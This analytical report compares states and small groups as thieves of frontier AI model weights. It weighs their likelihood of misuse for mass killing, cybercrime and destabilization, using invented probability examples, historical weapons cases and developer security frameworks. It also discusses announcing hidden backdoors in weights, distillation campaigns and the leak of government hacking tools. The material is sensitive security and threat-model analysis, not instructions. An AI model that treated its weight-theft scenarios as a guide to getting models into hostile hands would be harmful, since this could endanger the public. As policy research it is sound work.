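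The texts support difficulty and cost much more strongly as explanations. Google repeatedly weighs strong security against "costs to innovation", and Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the security it recommends for the industry. But cost can't be the whole explanation, since both companies recommend SL4 for models that automate research, where it would be just as expensive. They recommend it despite the expense when they think a state would gain enough from the theft.

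Another reason, which Anthropic gave openly for ASL-3, is that the model would add little to what a state can already do. Google implies something similar when it writes that actors with low to medium resources would gain the most help with weapons. In the formula from the first section, this added help is the difference between the chance of success with and without the model.

States may be the greater danger even if they would gain less than terrorist groups from a stolen model. The ranking also depends on how likely each is to get the weights and to attempt an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a terrorist group has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the weights, which would raise its chance of succeeding in a mass-casualty attack by 10 percentage points. A state has a 30 per cent chance of getting them and would gain half a point. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.0001 for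 the group and 0.0015 for the state, so the state looks fifteen times as dangerous. But if the group has an 80 per cent chance of attempting the attack and the state 1 per cent, the results are 0.00008 and 0.000015, which makes the group about five times as dangerous.

A developer that prioritizes keeping out small groups over keeping out states must believe either that a state would gain almost nothing from a stolen model or that it would probably not misuse one. The companies defend the first belief. They may also hold the second, but they offer no argument or evidence for it.

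In a passage about agreements between developers or governments, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. It adds that members of such a regime needn't treat each other as threats to their model weights. Members could then stop counting a state as a potential thief, even if it was as capable of theft as before, because they trusted the agreement to restrain it.

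## Which holders are likeliest to commit which harm

The table compares four kinds of holder, assuming each already has the stolen weights and can run them. "Able" therefore means able to carry out the harm, and "deterrable" means that a threat of punishment would probably prevent it. Russia is in the first row despite heavy sanctions because it has much more trade and influence to lose than North Korea.

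| Holder | Mass killing | Cybercrime | Destabilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established states | Willing: rarely, and mostly against weak victims. Able: yes. Deterrable: by a victim who can retaliate. Case: the Soviet biological programme | Willing: seldom as policy, but contractors steal for themselves. Able: yes. Deterrable: partly, through trade. Case: APT41 | Willing: yes. Able: yes. Deterrable: hardly, below the threshold of war. Case: Russian sabotage and propaganda |
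| Heavily sanctioned states and their hybrids | Willing: against weak victims. Able: yes, within limits. Deterrable: partly, by force. Case: Syria | Willing: very. Able: yes. Deterrable: hardly. Case: North Korea | Willing: yes. Able: moderately. Deterrable: hardly. Case: Iran's propaganda bodies |
| Criminal groups | Willing: hardly ever. Able: doubtful. Deterrable: probably, since it brings no profit. Case: none; GTG-2002 hit healthcare providers, but for money | Willing: very. Able: yes, and increasingly. Deterrable: only where police can reach them. Case: GTG-2002 | Willing: if someone pays. Able: moderately. Deterrable: partly. Case: firms that sell influence campaigns |
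| Terrorists and lone attackers | Willing: a few are, strongly. Able: poorly so far. Deterrable: hardly. Case: Aum Shinrikyo | Willing: perhaps, to raise funds. Able: moderately. Deterrable: hardly. Case: none clear | Willing: yes. Able: for single acts. Deterrable: hardly. Case: the Berlin power-cable arson |

The judgements on cybercrime by criminals and North Korea have the most evidence, because thefts are frequent and victims usually notice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes deepfake fraud and cyberattacks as growing in number and variety. The two cells without a clear case are guesses based on what these groups usually want. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of sabotage against AI models, expects criminals to prefer crimes that pay, such as ransomware or stealing weights. Terrorists will probably use AI for persuasion more often than for mass killing, since CSIS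 expects propaganda and recruitment to be among their most important uses.

States are able to carry out mass killings and a few terrorists want to, but holders with both the ability and the will are uncommon. There are two popular explanations for this.

### Amodei on motive and ability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "ability and motive may even be negatively correlated". Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers at random usually has none of these. Amodei fears that a model that could coach an average person through weeks of laboratory work would "break the correlation between ability and motive".

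Several cases fit the idea that motive and skill rarely occur together. The jihadists who tried to make ricin had the motive but little skill. The state-linked virologists in Anthropic's September report were skilled, but nobody has shown that they wanted to hurt anyone. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, that case doesn't fit, because he was an expert with a career to lose. Amodei lists Ivins and Aum as rare exceptions.

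Aum is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument than a rare exception would be, because an organisation can combine one person's motive with another's skill. Shoko Asahara, who led the cult, had the motive but no scientific training. His followers Seiichi Endo, who ran the germ programme, and Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist, had the training. Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader in a footnote. Syria's government also combined motive and skill, on a larger scale, using chemists and pilots who may never have wanted to gas anyone on their own account. Amodei sets governments aside at this point and discusses them later, so his claim is about individuals and very small groups.

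Terrorists' education is another difficulty for Amodei's claim that most people with the motive to attack lack the ability. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), cites his earlier study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets. All the masterminds had university degrees, and more than half of the 79 had attended university, most often to study engineering. Amodei replies that if an attack is hard, the people who succeed will be able, even if most people with the motive are not. That is a good answer to Bergen's study, which covered only successful attacks. But a list of successful attackers can't confirm Amodei's claim either, because it omits everyone who wanted to attack and couldn't.

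Righetti (2025) quantified the argument in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considered individuals or tiny groups who might start an epidemic with an engineered virus, and compared the present with a future in which AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan the attack. In the table, the expected attempts for each period are the product of the three figures above them, and include attempts that the police or others would stop.

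| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, now / with AI | 20% / 40% | 1% / 11% | 0.1% / 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able people, now / with AI | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Expected attempts a year, now / with AI | 0.009 / 0.018 | 0.006 / 0.132 | 0.002 / 0.040 |

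In Righetti's estimate, biology PhDs account for about half of the expected attempts now but only about a tenth with AI. He gets this shift even with roughly the opposite of a negative correlation, since he assumes an able biologist is ten times as likely to try as an able graduate in another field. His assumption is about trying to make a virus, which is narrower than wanting to kill and more likely to occur to a biologist. Amodei's conclusion therefore holds even if experts aren't unusually peaceful, as long as there are very many other people and a few of them have the motive.

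Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent (range 0.15 to 13 per cent). Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave slightly lower median estimates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had argued that if AI gave orders of magnitude more people the required skills, the risk would also grow by orders of magnitude. Righetti estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus would grow elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the people who gain the ability would be less likely to try.

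Nobody knows how many people can now make a live virus. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two specialists' estimates for American universities, one of 6,000 to 10,000 people and the other of 40 to 70. The specialists disagreed mainly about how hard it is to turn an assembled genome into a live virus and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night.

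The fewer people there are who could attack, the less a lack of attempts supports the claim that able people seldom want to. Suppose that none of them had tried in ten years. If there were 8,000 such people, each person's chance of trying in a given year would probably be below 1 in 27,000. If there were only 55, it could be as high as 1 in 180.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that violent people may not want to use biological weapons even when they can. Making one takes months of patience, could infect the attacker and doesn't suit someone who imagines himself as a soldier. He also notes that mass murderers copy each other's methods. Olvera adds that AI helps with bombs and cyberattacks too, so these remain easier than biological attacks. These are reasons to expect few attempts, but the methods in fashion change, and Aum kept trying for years.

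A model might also strengthen the motive. Mother Jones (2026) reports that specialists who assess potential attackers worry that chatbots could speed up violent thinking as well as planning, partly because technical answers give a troubled person a feeling of power. If they are right, a chatbot could increase both motive and ability in the same person.

TIME reports the criticism that AI companies concentrate on the lone virus-maker and neglect terrorist groups and states. Righetti deliberately leaves out states and says they need a separate analysis, so his numbers aren't evidence that lone attackers are more dangerous than governments.

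### Whether states hold back because they have more to lose

The other popular explanation is that states hold back because their enemies can bomb their territory and kill or depose their leaders. Put as a rule, an attacker who fears only punishment holds back when:

gain from the attack < P(identified) × P(punished if identified) × extra loss from the punishment

The rule works best for open attacks on enemies who can retaliate. Germany and Britain held back in the Second World War, as did Saddam Hussein against the American-led coalition in 1991. All three terms on the right were large in each case.

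Besides the fear of punishment, states have a practical reason not to use biological weapons. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, notes that these weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Olvera explains that an attacker can't aim a virus, and can't vaccinate his own population without revealing the plan. If a model helped to design a pathogen that spared the attacker's people, only the fear of punishment and whatever taboo remained would restrain the state.

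A state can reduce its chance of being punished by choosing a weak victim, as Syria, Iraq and Japan did, or by acting deniably, as in the sabotage in Europe that officials blame on Russia. Deniability makes it harder to identify the attacker, or at least to prove enough to justify a strong response. North Korea can't hide its thefts for long, but further sanctions would do its government little harm.

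North Korea still has a great deal to lose in a war. Its leaders could endure sanctions for robbing a cryptocurrency exchange, but not an invasion for killing a hundred thousand people in Seoul. A government that is nearly impossible to deter from theft can therefore still be possible to deter from open mass murder. Assad's government likewise ignored years of diplomatic penalties but gave up most of its chemical weapons when threatened with airstrikes.

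Some non-state groups also have something to lose. *AI Integrity* notes that terrorist organisations risk retaliation that could end their operations, and that domestic terrorists risk prosecution. The Islamic State had land, taxpayers and known leaders, but a coalition was already bombing it, so using mustard agent added little to its expected losses. The Houthis, who hope to go on governing much of Yemen, may be easier to deter. Deterrence depends on how much more an attacker could lose by attacking, and statehood is only a rough guide to that.

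### Officers, lawyers and rivals

A president who wants to use a weapon usually needs other people's cooperation, while a lone attacker has to convince only himself. Officers can refuse the president's order, lawyers can object, and rival departments can argue against the plan.

Objections from within a state have sometimes stopped it from using or keeping a weapon. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1969 America's military chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons, but the defence secretary and other officials doubted their usefulness, and Nixon gave them up. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that the Pentagon had considered hacking Serbia's civilian networks during the Kosovo war but held back, partly because of legal doubts. Its lawyers had warned that misusing cyberattacks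 could lead to war crimes charges. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, suggest that bureaucratic factors and military usefulness, as well as the technology itself, may influence whether governments adopt a weapon.

But the largest killings in history were organised by institutions. Rwanda's government used local officials, soldiers and militias to kill at least half a million people in about a hundred days in 1994. Japan's Unit 731 had doctors, budgets and a chain of command. Democracies are not exempt. The United States had lawyers, a free press and a vote in Congress, but it still invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that didn't exist. Bergen puts the number of Iraqi civilians killed in the invasion and the civil war at about 200,000, and no terrorist group has killed on that scale.

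People inside institutions also refuse harmful orders less often than one might hope. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a German police battalion of about 500 men. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of a Polish town, but first offered to excuse any of the battalion's older men who felt unable to do it. About a dozen men accepted. More found ways to stop once the shooting had begun, but the battalion still killed around 1,500 people that day.

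Institutions seem to restrain leaders best when the leaders are undecided or powerful officials disagree. When the people at the top agree on killing, the institution provides the planning, transport and obedient staff that a terrorist lacks. A government with a stolen model is therefore less likely than a violent loner to attack on impulse, but could do far more damage if it made mass killing its policy.

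AI could also weaken the restraint. Amodei writes that autocrats still need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that trained professionals are more likely than an automated drone army to object to unlawful orders. A stolen model could have the same effect in a weapons laboratory by doing the work of scientists who might have refused.

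### Gaps in the record

The record contains very few attempts at mass killing with unusual weapons, and many of the best-known became famous because something went badly wrong. One more success by a group like Aum would change the bottom row of the table. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios as a partial remedy, though imagining a scenario is not evidence that anyone will carry it out.

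Hidden programmes distort the record as well. An analyst in 1985 who relied on public evidence could have wrongly listed the Soviet Union as a country that had given up biological weapons. Some governments that look restrained today may be building weapons, and others may have carried out poisonings that doctors recorded as natural deaths. Scholars have also studied state restraint much less for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. NTI (2024), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found "limited rigorous discourse" on how to make biological weapons unattractive to states.

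It is also unclear how much a model would add to a state's own abilities. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This does not show that the model would help them, but it makes it harder to assume that states would gain almost nothing.

Unlike sarin or anthrax, a general-purpose model has everyday uses. Soviet leaders could keep germs in storage for decades because they had no use except as weapons. A government that stole a frontier model would want to use it every day for programming, translation and research, and each of those uses would give more people access to it. Starting work on a weapon with it might then take only a small decision by a few officials who already had access.

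## Whether keeping weights from small groups matters more than keeping them from states

A developer that can't keep every thief out has to decide which ones to focus on stopping. Some writers would start with small groups (criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, activists and lone individuals) because there are many of them and threats rarely deter them. Others would start with states because they have by far the best chance of stealing the weights. The two camps disagree about probabilities that nobody has measured, about which harms count, and about what happens to a copy once a government has it.

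### The case for small groups first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for concentrating on small groups. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They would rely on deterrence to restrain rival powers, since a government that tried to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its data centres. They consider terrorists less predictable, so they would limit what terrorists can do by keeping advanced chips and dangerous weights from them.

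Small groups are hard to stop except through good security, because there are so many of them. If 200 groups each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2 per cent. No government could threaten or bargain with all 200, and it might never have heard of some of them. Good security works against all of them at once. A company can reach SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop well-resourced gangs and terrorists, whereas in 2024 RAND thought SL5 was impossible. But every developer with a dangerous model would need that security, because a gang can pick the weakest target. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have made no public commitments on security.

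Hendrycks and his co-authors think that security good enough to stop a superpower is implausible and would do more harm than good. It could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, they write, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and the company would have to move everyone else to an isolated site. Rival governments might also see the site as a bid for dominance and attack it.

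Hendrycks and colleagues add that all states share an interest in keeping AI capabilities from terrorists. The United States and China are unlikely to stop spying on each other's AI companies, but neither gains if a cult gets a model that can design viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure nuclear material and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because Russia was poor at the time and wanted the help, and it still refuses to open the military institutes where Soviet scientists worked on germs.

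Their claim that terrorists and other hostile non-state actors are "far more likely to create bioweapons" than states needs narrowing. History suggests that states are more likely to create them, since the Soviet Union and Japan built large arsenals, while Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make a working germ weapon. It is more plausible that non-state actors are more likely than states to release a pathogen without caring who dies.

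They also count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors who must not get advanced AI. North Korea surely belongs on that list, but its hackers are more skilled than the terrorists and disgruntled insiders whom the proposed security is meant to stop, so a developer that followed the advice exactly could still lose its weights to one of these states.

### The case for states first

States have the means to steal frontier weights, but small groups rarely do. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and no gang is estimated to have a similar capacity. Gekker and colleagues report that states are also seeking access to American AI by recruiting employees and placing their own people in remote jobs under false identities.

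In a footnote, Banerjee considers a future in which AI makes hacking so easy that even weak attackers can steal from AI companies. He still wouldn't worry much about them, and calls state thieves "worse and scarier". The footnote doesn't explain why, and he describes the essay as hastily written, but his main text suggests a reason. A developer may be using an unreleased model internally. If that model made AI research five times as fast, a country that stole it could overtake its rivals, but a criminal gang would have no research programme to speed up.

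The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* applies similar reasoning to China. It warns that a stolen internal model could help Chinese hackers find unknown software flaws and write malware that avoids detection. Chinese developers could also use the model to train smaller, cheaper ones, which would weaken American limits on chip exports. China's military already uses American open-weight models, so it would probably use a stolen one.

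Much of the harm from Chinese theft is to American power. If a Chinese company used a stolen model to undercut OpenAI's prices, the theft would be serious, but nobody would have used the model to kill, defraud or destabilize anyone. One can therefore agree with The Cipher Brief that China is the most important thief and still think that terrorists are the most important misusers. Theft by a state could also lead to misuse if faster research gives the state better weapons or hacking tools, but that depends on what it later decides to do with them.

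### A worked example

The example below compares the danger of mass killing from two kinds of thief, states and small groups. Every input is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each column treats all states, or all small groups, as a single thief.

| | States | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of getting the weights | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Assumed chance of then attempting mass killing | 0.001 | 0.1 |
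| Chance of an attempt (product) | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Assumed chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a successful attack (product) | 0.00015 | 0.0002 |

States are fifteen times as likely as small groups to get the weights, but small groups that have them are a hundred times as likely to attempt mass killing. An attempt by a small group is therefore about seven times as likely as one by a state. States are more likely to succeed when they try, so successful attacks by the two are almost equally likely. If a state's attack killed twice as many people as a group's, the state would be the greater danger.

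Two of the assumptions favour the small-groups-first view. The 0.001 for states is a tenth of the figure in this report's earlier examples. At 0.01, the chance of an attempt by a state would be 0.003, higher than the groups' 0.002. The 0.1 for groups is also high, because the groups best able to steal a model are criminals, who hardly ever want to kill on a large scale. If 99 in 100 small groups that stole a model were criminals with no such aim, and the other was a terrorist group with an 80 per cent chance of trying, the chance of an attempt by a small group would be 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.00016, about half the original 0.0003 for states. That calculation ignores the possibility that the criminals sell or publish the model.

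States can pass on a model too. Assume that a state's stolen copy reaches a small group with probability 0.05, and that the group is as willing to use it as before:

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0015

That is the chance of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and it is a little lower than the 0.002 from direct theft. Suppose a developer improves its security and cuts the chance from direct theft by small groups by 90 per cent, to 0.0002. The chance through states is unchanged and is now more than seven times as large. The developer has followed the small-groups-first view, but the total chance that a small group attempts mass killing with its model has fallen only from 0.0035 to 0.0017.

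When the same figures are grouped by who stole the weights and adjusted for the chance of success, theft by small groups contributes 0.0002 to the danger and theft by states contributes 0.0003. Half of the states' share comes from their own attacks and half from copies that reach small groups. Cutting small-group theft by 90 per cent removes 0.00018 of the danger. A developer would have to prevent 60 per cent of state thefts to get the same reduction, which might be possible against North Korea but looks doubtful against China. It therefore makes sense to begin with small groups. But once the developer has stopped 90 per cent of their thefts, about 94 per cent of the remaining danger comes from theft by states.

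In practice, developers don't face a strict choice between the two, because most measures that hinder a state's hackers also hinder a gang. They mostly have to decide how far up RAND's scale to go. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company expected to need a higher standard against state thieves later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

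There is also a cheap measure that would work mainly on states. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that companies could announce, truthfully or not, that they have hidden backdoors in their weights. A government that wanted to run its ministries or weapons on a stolen model would have to take that possibility seriously, but someone who only wanted instructions for making a poison could ignore it.

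The example still exaggerates the danger from states because it includes attacks that would have succeeded without the model. Suppose that, without it, states would have succeeded 45 per cent of the time and small groups 1 per cent. The added danger from states' own attacks would then be only 0.000015, compared with 0.00018 from direct theft by small groups and 0.000135 from copies that pass through states. On these assumptions, states' own attacks add little danger, but about 40 per cent of the total added danger comes from copies that states failed to keep to themselves.

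### Cybercrime and destabilization

The ranking reverses for the other two harms. The next table keeps the same assumed chances of getting the weights (0.3 and 0.02) and changes only the assumed willingness to attempt each harm.

| Harm | States: assumed willingness | States: chance of an attempt | Small groups: assumed willingness | Small groups: chance of an attempt | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
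| Mass killing | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.002 | Small groups, by about 7 times |
| Cybercrime | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.018 | States, by about 8 times |
| Destabilization | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.004 | States, by about 68 times |

States lead on cybercrime because North Korea steals as state policy and other governments' contractors steal on their own time. Small groups are more willing to commit cybercrime but much less likely to have the model. If someone published the weights, both would have them, and criminals would overtake states. Publication would narrow states' lead on destabilization but not eliminate it, because governments routinely take grey-zone action. The table doesn't show how much the model would add in each case, which would probably be very little for propaganda and a good deal more for hacking.

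Whether small groups or states are the greater danger overall depends on how much worse mass killing is than the other harms. When the table's rows are added up, small groups are the greater danger only if an attempt at mass killing is more than about 230 times as harmful as an attempt at cybercrime or destabilization. An attack that could kill thousands of people might easily be that much worse than a robbery. But each thief is counted only once in the table, and a state could use a stolen model against hundreds of companies. Developers can use this weighting to defend designing their weapons-related security mainly against small groups, but the same reasoning doesn't support a low security standard for models that are good at hacking.

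### Would a state's copy leak?

The example's result depended largely on the 0.05 chance that a state's copy reaches a small group. A government might hand over a copy on purpose or lose one.

In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Lieber and Press considered whether a state would deliberately give terrorists a nuclear bomb. A leader who doesn't fear retaliation can attack directly, so giving terrorists a bomb makes sense only if the sponsor can stay anonymous. They found that, over a decade, investigators had identified the attackers in 97 per cent of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Worldwide, the figure was 73 per cent for attacks that killed more than 100 people and 40 per cent for those that killed four or fewer, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's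 *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013).

Lieber and Press argued that a terrorist group armed with a nuclear weapon by a state could easily be linked to that state. Few states sponsor terrorism, and Pakistan was the only one of them with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Their shorter brief for the Belfer Center, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that a state would trust a nuclear attack only to a group it had worked with for years, and that this relationship would reveal the state's role.

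The argument is weaker for a stolen model, mainly because the second link is so much harder to trace. Only a few countries can make the material for a bomb, but a terrorist might have used an open-weight model, a commercial chatbot or a copy from any of several thieves. Investigators might never learn that he had used a model. The secret trigger phrase that Banerjee proposes could identify the stolen model if they found a copy, but it wouldn't reveal who had passed it on. If investigators have a 97 per cent chance of naming the group and then a 95 per cent chance of naming its sponsor, the sponsor faces exposure 92 per cent of the time. If the second figure is 10 per cent, it faces exposure about 10 per cent of the time. (Both of the figures for sponsors are assumptions.)

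Even the 97 per cent figure may not hold for biological attacks. Nobody noticed Aum's releases in 1990, and doubts remain about who posted the anthrax letters in 2001. Governments also give non-nuclear weapons to their allies. Iran has supplied rockets to Hezbollah in Lebanon and missiles to the Houthis in Yemen, although everyone knows where they come from. A leader might see a general-purpose model as more like a rocket than a nuclear bomb, but he would still have reasons not to share it, since the group might expose the theft or use the model against him. A state therefore seems unlikely to give a stolen model deliberately to a group bent on mass killing, but the reasons are weaker than for nuclear weapons.

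Losing a copy by accident or theft is more plausible than deliberate transfer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agreed with Lieber and Press about deliberate transfer but thought their scenario was far-fetched, and that terrorists were more likely to steal material from a badly guarded store and build a crude bomb. The world then had roughly 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so the amount needed for one bomb could disappear within the accounting errors. The theft of a model would be even harder to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

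The American hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, including the one used in WannaCry, are the main evidence that governments lose this kind of asset. When WannaCry spread, the NSA had not publicly admitted the tools were its own, but Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, told South Carolina Public Radio (2017) that there was "basically no doubt". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that exploits held by governments had leaked "repeatedly", and compared the loss to the theft of the American military's Tomahawk missiles, Fortune (2017) reported. Microsoft had a reason to blame the NSA, because the flaw was in Microsoft's software, but the CIA had also recently lost hacking tools.

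Nobody in Washington chose to arm North Korea, so the fear of retaliation that Lieber and Press rely on could not have prevented the transfer. The leak also casts doubt on Banerjee's expectation that diplomatic consequences would deter a state from publishing a stolen model. Roberts (2017) reported in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* that the Shadow Brokers were widely believed to have ties to the Russian government. If that belief was right, a state published another state's digital weapons and used a front to avoid most of the diplomatic consequences.

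But the case supports only part of the worry about small groups. Although criminals used the leaked tools, governments carried out the two most destructive attacks with them, WannaCry and NotPetya. Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. Defenders could also install an update to close the flaw that the attacks exploited. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) points out that the company had issued it on 14 March, a month before the leak, but many computers still didn't have it. Defenders would have no such remedy after a leak of weights, because no single update could make a leaked model useless.

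These leaks don't give a rate, because nobody outside knows how many agencies kept such tools safe. If we assume that twenty agencies guarded similar collections for ten years and two lost theirs, the chance of a leak is 1 per cent per agency per year, or about 5 per cent over five years, the same as in the worked example. But a five-year-old model would be nearly worthless. If open models catch up within eight months, only leaks during those eight months matter, and the chance of one falls to about 0.7 per cent. The estimate for the route through states is then 0.3 × 0.007 × 0.1, or about 0.0002, no more than for direct theft after the developer has improved its security. A government that let thousands of officials use the model every day would run a higher risk of a leak than an agency guarding a secret tool.

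### What each side could use instead

If small groups can download an open model nearly as good as a stolen one, keeping the stolen one from them prevents little harm. The gap may be especially small for written biological knowledge. Zhang describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI ran before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading Chinese open models did about as well. Closed models have improved since then, and a written test can't measure whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

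Those who want to put small groups first therefore have to worry about publication as well as theft. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider the public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, and they want an international ban on publishing models that match expert virologists. Without a limit like this, a developer could spend heavily on guarding its weights, only for another company to publish an equivalent model a few months later.

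States have other substitutes. China can use its own models, and its companies can improve them by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American government's cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this made development faster and cheaper.

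According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. That is hard for outsiders to judge, and some details are odd. The models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1 include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. A state can also know about the practice without ordering it, so the accusation doesn't make the companies arms of the state. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* reports that the agencies still warned that the resulting models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities.

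Distillation is not a full substitute for stolen weights. A company can't distill a model that its developer hasn't released, and it can't easily collect answers that the developer's filters block. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies advise American companies to give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or to switch them to weaker models without telling them. A thief with the weights would face none of these limits and could query the model as often as their hardware allowed. A state would therefore gain more from stealing the weights as developers get better at stopping distillation.

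Russia and North Korea have no AI industry comparable to China's, but they can download the models Chinese companies publish, and so can terrorists and criminals. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If so, some of a closed American model's ability reached the public without anyone stealing its weights. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much, and Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models in the joint British and American hacking tests. But better security on Anthropic's servers would not have prevented this, whether it was designed to stop small groups or states.
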